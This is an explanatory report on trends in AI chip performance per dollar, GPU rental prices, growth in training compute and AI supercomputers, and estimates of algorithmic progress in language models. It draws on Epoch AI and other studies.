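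The average weights each chip by the money spent on it. If 90% of the money goes to chips that score 1 and 10% to chips that score 5, the average is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The average can rise because new chips are better, because old ones get cheaper, or because buyers change what they buy.

The same H100 chip provided 25% more computation per dollar in late 2025 than in early 2023, because its price fell and the study adjusts for inflation. The switch to Blackwell had a much bigger effect. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 rose from 6% of spending in 2024 to 66% in 2025.

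Export rules partly explain why average performance per dollar rose only 6% between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. To comply with the rules, NVIDIA sold China the H20, a deliberately slowed chip with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and buyers spent $12 billion on it in 2024. If the H20 is left out, the average rose 15%, according to a calculation from Epoch AI's table.

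From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted rate of 49% is higher because the first quarter was well above the fitted line. Without the inflation adjustment, the fitted rate is 45%.

### Operations times bits

Epoch AI measures a chip's speed by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, so its score is 15,840 trillion either way. Halving the length of the numbers raises a chip's score only if its operations per second more than double, as they do when the GB300 switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

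The choice of unit makes a large difference. The next table compares the H100 at $26,000 with the GB300 at about $42,000, a price calculated from Epoch AI's comparison of the GB300 with the P100, given below. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second for dense data.

| What the buyer counts | H100 | GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5× | 1.6× |
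| Operations times bits | 15,840 | 60,000 | 3.8× | 2.3× |
| Operations in the shortest format | 1,980 (8-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 7.6× | 4.7× |

A company that trains in 16-bit numbers gets 1.6 times as much computation for its money, while one that can answer questions in 4-bit numbers gets 4.7 times as much. Epoch AI's unit falls between the two, so it is reasonable to use for an average over all buyers.

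Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Amazon's Trainium2 has 4.4 times. The TPU v6e is slightly slower than an H100, but Epoch AI prices it at cost, about $4,100, while NVIDIA's prices include its profit. In the quarter to October 2026, NVIDIA kept about 75% of its revenue after production costs, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). If that margin applied to the GB300, the chip would cost NVIDIA a quarter of its selling price to make. Priced at cost, it would have 9.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with the TPU's 5.9. This is a rough estimate because the margin covers all of NVIDIA's products, but it suggests that the TPU's advantage comes from pricing and not from better engineering.

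### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the much older P100. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it does about 37 times as much computation per dollar. Over nine years, that gives b = ln(37)/9 = 0.40, or 49% a year, the same as the rate for 2023–2025.

The exact match is partly luck. The long comparison includes the arrival of tensor cores in 2017, which the recent data don't cover, and the recent average also reflects buyers switching chips. The 200-fold gain also uses the GB300's 4-bit speed. At 16 bits, the GB300 is about 120 times as fast as the P100 and 22 times as fast per dollar, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year.

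Another comparison shows how much the choice of number format can matter. Epoch AI says that the H100, at $34,000, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, which cost $5,700. That figure seems to compare 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100. If both chips use 16-bit numbers, the H100 does only about eight times as much per dollar.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

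In 2022, Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72) across 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. It combined two older datasets, removed duplicates, and left out GPUs from before 2006 because it could not check their speeds.

Epoch AI compared this with estimates from a 2019 study by Bergal, who had found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and 1.8 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds, the combined multiplication and addition that tensor cores do in bulk. *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a 2026 paper on whether to keep or recreate AI-generated content, also found a large difference between number formats. It used Epoch AI's data on data-centre GPUs and found that the price of a given speed fell 30% a year for 16-bit formats, and 41% a year when shorter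 formats were included. When the price falls 30% a year, a dollar buys 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much speed each year, so performance per dollar grows 43% a year.

| Study | Chips | Operations counted | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs | 32-bit | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Bergal, 2019 | GPUs | 16-bit fused | 47% | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs | 32-bit | 33% | 2.5 years |
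| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best value in each month | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 43% | 1.9 years |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?*, 2026 | Data-centre GPUs | Including shorter formats | 69% | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Average purchase, 2023–2025 | Operations times bits | 49% | 1.7 years |

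Number formats explain much of the spread in these rates. Bergal's slowest and fastest rates come from the same study, but the fastest is based on only nine data points, which Epoch AI considers too few to trust.

Number formats can't explain why Bergal and Epoch AI disagree about 32-bit operations. Part of the reason may be that Bergal followed the best-value GPUs at each point in time. Epoch AI's trend for the best-value GPUs is slower than its trend for all GPUs, but still much faster than Bergal's. In 2018, the Median Group estimated a doubling time of 1.5 years, but its estimate had errors that Epoch AI reported and the group later corrected.

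GPUs used in AI research improved faster than the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI suspected that it arose because laboratories had started buying better GPUs. The same doubt applies to the 49% rate, since the average rose fastest while buyers were switching to Blackwell.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rates for the 16-bit speed and launch price of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs imply that speed per dollar grew about 37% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Most of these results fit growth of roughly 30% to 45% a year when the number format stays the same over many years. The higher rates usually include a switch to formats with fewer bits.

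### Rental prices in 2026

Many AI companies rent GPUs by the hour. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, because newer chips do the same work for less. Most people in the market expected H100 rents to fall when Blackwell arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Instead, the hourly price under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28% less time on the same chip in March than in October.

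SemiAnalysis attributes the higher rental price to growing demand from AI agents and from image and video generation. Higher memory prices also made servers so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or cancelled new clusters, which reduced supply. An H100 rented out constantly at $2.35 an hour brings in its $26,000 purchase price in about 15 months, compared with 21 months at $1.70. The rent also has to cover the rest of the server, the building and the electricity, so the owner takes longer to break even.

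Other chips' rents rose even more. From January to October 2026, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Ornn Data figures that Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* quotes from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The B200's rent therefore rose 63% relative to the H100's. For a company that used both chips in the same way, the ratio of the B200's speed per dollar to the H100's was 39% lower in October than in January.

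The level of rents is harder to measure than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised price, based on only 36 listings, was $3.53. SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals are under private contracts of at least six months, and that cloud companies often change their advertised prices only after contract prices have moved.

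Advertised rental prices have risen most for the newest chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median hourly price for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. For chips from 2020–2023 it rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older chips it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians also depend on which chips and companies are listed each month.

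In November, NVIDIA said that customers were renewing long Hopper rentals at up to twice the original rate, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's introduction, according to Observer. NVIDIA benefits if people believe its chips hold their value. But in the same month, SemiAnalysis saw contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fall 10%, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, and Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026) reported cuts of up to 35% at SpaceX. Musk said that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large clusters with fast networks. His company rents out such clusters, so he has an interest too. A rent that rose 60% and then fell 10% would still be 44% above its starting level.

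NVIDIA said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, even though chip rents had risen. Rent is the price of a chip's time, and software determines how many tokens the chip produces in that time.

### Better chips and more chips

Growth in the computing capacity sold each year equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly table is detailed enough to separate the two. The totals below are sums of its quarterly figures. The last row uses H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed.

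| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, in 2025 dollars | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.08 |
| Capacity sold, in H100 equivalents | 1.3 million | 5.0 million | 15.7 million |

From 2023 to 2024, spending rose about 3.1-fold and performance per dollar rose 1.23-fold, so the computing capacity sold rose about 3.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the gain in performance per dollar accounts for ln(1.23)/ln(3.8), or 15%, of that growth. From 2024 to 2025, spending rose only 1.6-fold while performance per dollar rose 1.91-fold, so performance per dollar accounts for 57% of the growth in capacity.

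Capacity rose almost 12-fold from 2023 to 2025, and better value accounts for about 35% of the growth. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, buyers would have acquired only 2.4 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2023.

The computing capacity sold in a single product line can also grow through higher volume or faster chips. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier dataset that NVIDIA sold about 57,000 H100s and H200s in the first quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. Nearly all of that 14-fold growth in capacity came from volume, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose about 65% from the previous quarter while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI, so the average TPU it shipped was about 21% faster.

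Spending and chip quality also affect each other. Large orders pay for developing the next chip, and a chip that makes AI services cheaper brings in more customers. The calculation measures how much each factor grew, but not how much companies would have spent if chips had stopped improving.

### Training runs before and after 2010

Rising spending has also driven the growth of training runs. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the computation used to train 123 AI systems since the 1950s. Before about 2010, training computation doubled roughly every 20 months, or grew about 52% a year. The LeNet networks of 1989 and 1998 fit that rate closely. Computing per dollar grew at a similar pace, so AI researchers could train larger systems without spending much more.

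After 2010 the doubling time fell to about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Chips improved more slowly than that. If performance per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, the remaining 2.9-fold had to come from larger budgets or from running existing chips for longer. Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of very large models, which companies began training in late 2015 with 10 to 100 times the computation of other models.

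Since 2020, training computation for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43-fold annual growth in computation per dollar. That agrees well with the chip studies, although training costs depend on more than the price of chips.

### The growth of AI supercomputers

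*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large clusters of AI chips that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. It measures growth among the leading clusters by fitting trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started. The table compares these trends with the leading clusters at the beginning and end of the period. Summit belongs to the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus.

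| | Trend per year | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | 1.6× | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| 16-bit speed per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 1.6× | 125 | 990 |
| Total 16-bit speed, million trillion FLOP/s | 2.5× | 3.5 | 200 |
| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9× | $200 million | $7 billion |
| Power | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW |

More chips and faster chips contributed about equally to the 2.5-fold annual growth in speed. But the faster chips also cost more, so higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending grew 1.9-fold a year, so speed per dollar grew 2.5/1.9 = 1.32-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles every two and a half years, as in Epoch AI's study of 470 GPUs.

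Power use rose almost exactly as fast as cost. Epoch AI found that computation per watt and computation per dollar have also improved at similar rates for chips in general. A company that doubles its spending on AI chips therefore needs roughly twice the electricity.

The two clusters in the table give much lower growth than the fitted trends. Colossus was 58 times as fast as Summit about six years later, which is only 1.9-fold growth a year because Summit was unusually large for its time. Speed per dollar rose only 1.7-fold between them. Governments often get larger discounts than companies, which would make Summit look like especially good value.

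Pilz and colleagues warn that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and that their cost estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. The shift in ownership toward companies is clearer. Companies owned less than 40% of the capacity in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Their leading clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities.

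Even the computing power of company clusters grew more slowly than the computation used in training runs. Companies' move to shorter number formats explains part of the difference. Counting each chip's fastest format raises the growth of their clusters from 2.7-fold to 3.0-fold a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times as long each year. Together these give 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2-fold growth a year, which matches the measured growth in training computation from 2018 to 2024. But companies can't keep lengthening runs at that rate, because a model that takes years to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

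Single sites have grown even faster since then. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest known AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 80,000 H100 equivalents to 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in Memphis by November 2026.

### New capacity worldwide

Total chip sales are a better measure of the industry's growth than the largest sites, which show how far a few companies have concentrated their chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT.

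After a surge in sales, the total stock of computing capacity can grow faster than sales for a while, because each new quarter's sales are large compared with everything sold before. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. For NVIDIA's chips alone, it found growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019, a period that includes several years before the surge.

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. NVIDIA's results suggest that higher spending again contributed more to this growth in 2026 than better value did. Observer reports that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October. If all spending on AI chips grew by a similar factor and capacity grew 2.5-fold, computation per dollar would have risen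 only about 1.2-fold. This estimate is rough because NVIDIA's revenue also includes networking equipment and isn't adjusted for inflation.

A slow year for performance per dollar would fit the pattern of 2023 and early 2024, when most buyers were still on the same generation of chips. By 2026 they had largely switched to Blackwell, and sales of its successor, Rubin, were only beginning. NVIDIA's first production shipments of Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, a little under a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue.

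## Have algorithms improved faster than hardware?

For large language models, algorithms have probably improved faster than hardware. The best-known estimate is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys has grown roughly 1.4-fold a year. Newer estimates for algorithms range from 6-fold to 60-fold a year but are very uncertain. Small models have gained much less from better algorithms, perhaps no more than from cheaper chips, because some of the most important inventions help mainly in large training runs.

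An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. In AI, estimates of algorithmic progress usually cover the design of the network, the training method and the choice of training data, because published results rarely let anyone separate the three. Researchers fix a level of performance and compare how much computation different methods need to reach it:

efficiency gain = computation with the old method / computation with the new method

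If a new method needs a quarter of the operations for the same result, the gain is fourfold. A laboratory can then do, on the same budget, work that used to take four times as many chips.

### Algorithms in computing generally

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined progress in logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. It found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Chess programs, for example, improved by about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and faster computers probably accounted for around half of that.

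The rates varied a lot. In competitions for solving logic problems, the programs got 5–15% better a year. Some programs for mixed-integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some answers must be whole numbers, doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. Grace warns that people tend to write about problems on which progress has been fast, and that mixed-integer programming attracted attention for this reason. A later comparison, cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), supports her caution. It found that such programs became 50 times as fast between about 2001 and 2020, doubling in speed only every three and a half years or so, while hardware became 20 times as fast.

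*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) avoided much of this selection problem by taking its list from 57 textbooks. It identified 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, and traced their improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new algorithm had replaced one whose running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

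The size of the problem matters even for less dramatic inventions. Suppose an old method for sorting a list of n items takes n² steps and a new one takes n·log₂(n). The new method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items, 50,000 times as fast for a million and 33 million times as fast for a billion. Sherry and Thompson therefore calculated the yearly improvement for three problem sizes and compared it with the improvement in processors from 1978 to 2017:

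| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only on problems with more than about a trillion items. Algorithms improved in rare, large steps, while hardware improved fairly smoothly. The study covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer and rates them by their worst-case performance. Training a neural network has no exact answer, so the results don't transfer directly to AI, but problem size matters there too.

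### The computation needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to image recognition. They retrained AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, and found that the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They then trained later networks and stopped each one when it reached the same accuracy. The computation for each is

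operations per image × images per pass × number of passes through the data

The next table shows how many times smaller each part became, compared with AlexNet.

| Network | Year | Fewer passes | Fewer operations per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
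| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much work on each image as AlexNet, but it learned so quickly that it needed less computation overall. EfficientNet needed 4 passes through the data, compared with AlexNet's 90. The necessary computation fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is a factor of 1.7 a year, or a halving about every 16 months.

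Hernandez and Brown compare this with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same seven years. But the result depends on the measure of hardware progress. At the long-run rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the 16-bit speed of NVIDIA's fastest GPUs grows 39-fold in seven years, almost as much as the algorithms improved, while speed per dollar grows 9-fold.

The 44-fold figure also depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been only 30-fold. But the method leaves out everything AlexNet itself contributed, because the count starts when a network first reaches the target. It also leaves out shorter number formats and better use of the chips, which can matter a great deal. In a contest to train another image network, ResNet-50, as cheaply as possible, the cost fell 184-fold in less than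 a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the operations needed to match ResNet-50 fell only 10-fold in about four years.

Progress was faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less computation to match a 2014 system. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted a lot of investment and seen large gains, so their rates may not apply to AI as a whole.

### Three estimates for language models

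Ho and colleagues used 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023. They held perplexity fixed, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. Few of the models had exactly the same perplexity, so the team fitted a formula for the prediction error L:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

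N_eff is the effective number of parameters and D_eff is the effective amount of training data. Each is the actual amount multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication, and the fitted growth rates of these factors measure algorithmic progress. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so gains in the two multiply. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective computation would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

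The actual estimate of the halving time is also about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The computation needed to reach a given perplexity therefore fell about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At that rate, the total gain over 2014–2023 would be about 22,000-fold, though no two models in the data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. The computation used for training grew about a million-fold over the same years, so bigger training runs contributed more than better algorithms did.

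*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 with Epoch AI's data and methods, holds a broader measure fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills into one capability score, which allows comparisons between models too far apart to take the same test usefully. It assumes that

capability = k·ln(computation) + b

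where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, the team compared small and large models from the same family, which share a training method. It then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the factor is about 6.

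The range around that figure is 1 to 50. Only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough public data to estimate k, and each had four models. The first two give estimates of fivefold and fourfold progress a year. The third, Llama 3.1, gives about 20-fold, because its larger models gained less from their extra computation, so the calculation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The team is suspicious of this result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

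The third estimate, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025. It uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less computation than any before. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall per year in the computation needed to reach a given score. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a 57-fold fall, rounded to 60 in the title.

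The lines' slopes vary widely. The computation needed to reach a score of 45 fell 30,000-fold a year, while for a score of 50 it fell 2.1-fold, though that figure rests on only two efficient models. Most of the other rates are between 6-fold and 26-fold a year. The author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Why the estimates disagree

The MIRI estimate is highest mainly because it measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation other developers need to reach an old level of capability falls. Ho and colleagues and *Rosetta Stone* focus more on how much improved methods help the leading models. Catching up is easier because later developers know that the goal is reachable and often know how someone reached it. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early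 example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT while using only 3% of its training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. *Rosetta Stone* excludes models known to come from distillation.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also worked on *Rosetta Stone*, objected that the MIRI result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used so much computation that later models could easily be more efficient. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Shah withdrew that objection. He still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much between scores, but he agreed that threefold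 was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

Newer models also get more of their ability from post-training, which teaches an already trained language model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Ho and colleagues left this out. Including it raises measured progress, but reasoning models do more computation for each answer. This moves some of the computation from training to use, and none of the three estimates counts that part. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

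The estimate is also statistically uncertain because Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Anson Ho, who led that study, discusses this weakness in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most computation, the formula can fail to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that true growth could be as much as nine times slower as a result. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

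A direct comparison of two models gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 had several years earlier, but scores far higher on a general knowledge test. Epoch AI calculates that this implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more figures in that range. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. A study of what people pay to use open models found about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware, but it supports the other figures only indirectly because it concerns the cost of running models.

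### Better methods or better data

Even a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency seems hard to explain with new inventions alone. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet both models are transformers with fairly similar designs.

Better training data could account for much of the difference. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees larger changes in network design since 2024. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text for the skills they want, and data suppliers earn billions of dollars from them. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by pairing model designs ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2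 with older and newer datasets. The datasets ranged from a 2019 collection of 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, a much larger 2025 collection that a trained program had filtered for quality. Their results suggest that most of the progress in that period came from data, though they present this reading as naive.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives data a smaller role. It cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the best one had a claimed tenfold gain. The comparison doesn't cover the newest datasets.

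### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small transformers, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most improvements cut computation by less than half. Multiplying the individual savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard type of language network before the transformer. Improvements often overlap, so each one leaves less for the next to save. Including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokens and networks that use only some of their weights at a time raises the total to about 76-fold, which still leaves a 290-fold gap.

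One proposed explanation is that some inventions save more computation when the training run is larger. Suppose the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.08) for an old network and C^(−0.10) for a new one, where C is the number of operations used in training. To match an old network trained with C operations, the new one needs a number of operations proportional to C^(0.08/0.10) = C^0.8. The ratio of old to new is therefore proportional to C^0.2, so the new network's advantage grows tenfold each time training runs grow 100,000-fold, even without further inventions.

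Their experiments showed this pattern. A transformer reached an easy target with 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM, and a harder one with 29 times less. They then extended the trend to a large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Source of gain by 2023 | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
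| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second row comes from a discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Correcting this, like adopting the transformer, matters more in larger runs. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year since 2012, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold but faster than the growth in computation per dollar.

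For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, the total gain was only about 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year if it took the same 11 years. A university group that trains small models may therefore have gained as much from cheaper chips as from better algorithms.

The weak point is the extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the trend has to hold over another five powers of ten. Over that range, a small error in the exponent would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But Ho and colleagues had already warned that their 22,000-fold figure ignored changes in efficiency with scale, which Sherry and Thompson found to be common among ordinary algorithms.

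If the explanation is right, the measured rate also depends on the older method used for comparison. If developers keep training the same modern type of network with increasing amounts of computation, its efficiency appears to rise 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because its advantage over them grows with scale, but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. Using the 63% figure as a forecast would therefore predict continued algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hasn't changed.

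### Components and algorithms side by side

The table compares the hardware rates from earlier sections with the rates for algorithms. The rate for algorithms is how much the computation needed for the same result falls each year.

| | Period | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-disk density | 2012–2025 | 1.09× | 8.5 years |
| Hard-disk capacity per dollar | 2012–2025 | 1.15× | 5 years |
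| Memory bandwidth of the fastest GPUs | 2007–2025 | 1.29× | 2.7 years |
| 16-bit speed of the fastest GPUs | 2007–2025 | 1.69× | 1.3 years |
| Computation per dollar, average AI chip bought | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Algorithms, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 1.3 years |
| Algorithms, small language models | 2012–2023 | about 1.3× | about 2.5 years |
| Algorithms, language models at a fixed perplexity | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
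| Algorithms, language models at a fixed capability score | up to 2025 | 6× (1 to 50) | 5 months |
| Algorithms, catching up with earlier models | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

The fairest comparison is between algorithms and computation per dollar over the same years, because both show how the cost of a fixed result falls. Over the 2010s and early 2020s, computation per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year for a fixed number format. Algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, about three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Because the two gains multiply, the cost of reaching a given perplexity fell about 3.9-fold a year, and algorithms contributed about three-quarters of that on the same scale.

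From 2023 to 2025, computation per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, while *Rosetta Stone* estimates that algorithms improved sixfold a year. By the central figures, algorithms improved much faster than hardware, but the lower end of the range for algorithms would mean no progress.

Comparing algorithms with the speed of the fastest GPUs is less fair, because those GPUs also became much more expensive. The table leaves out the cost of developing algorithms. A chip's price covers part of its development cost, but the estimates for algorithms include only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it.

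Improvements in memory bandwidth and disks can't be compared with algorithmic progress in the same way as improvements in arithmetic speed. An algorithm that halves the number of operations doesn't make a chatbot faster if memory bandwidth limits its speed, and it doesn't shrink a training dataset on disk. Progress in data compression would be a better comparison for disk density.

### Can the two be separated?

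A separate objection to all these comparisons is that progress in algorithms depends on progress in hardware. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers get faster. The post predicted that algorithms able to use many processors at once would keep improving after single processors stopped getting much faster. The transformer fits that prediction, since it can process all the words of a training text at the same time, while an LSTM must process them in order.

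Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the objection. If an invention saves little computation in a small experiment but a lot in a large one, a laboratory without large computers may never notice its value. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones. For both reasons, laboratories need large computers for research as well as for the final training run.

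Still, experiments can sometimes separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better hardware. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which a team ran new programs for solving logic problems on computers from about 1999, and old programs on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 is a similar test for language models, since the amount of computation is the same. It shows that better methods and data can help a lot without a larger training run. But finding those improvements may have required larger runs elsewhere, especially if the newer model learned from text written by bigger models.

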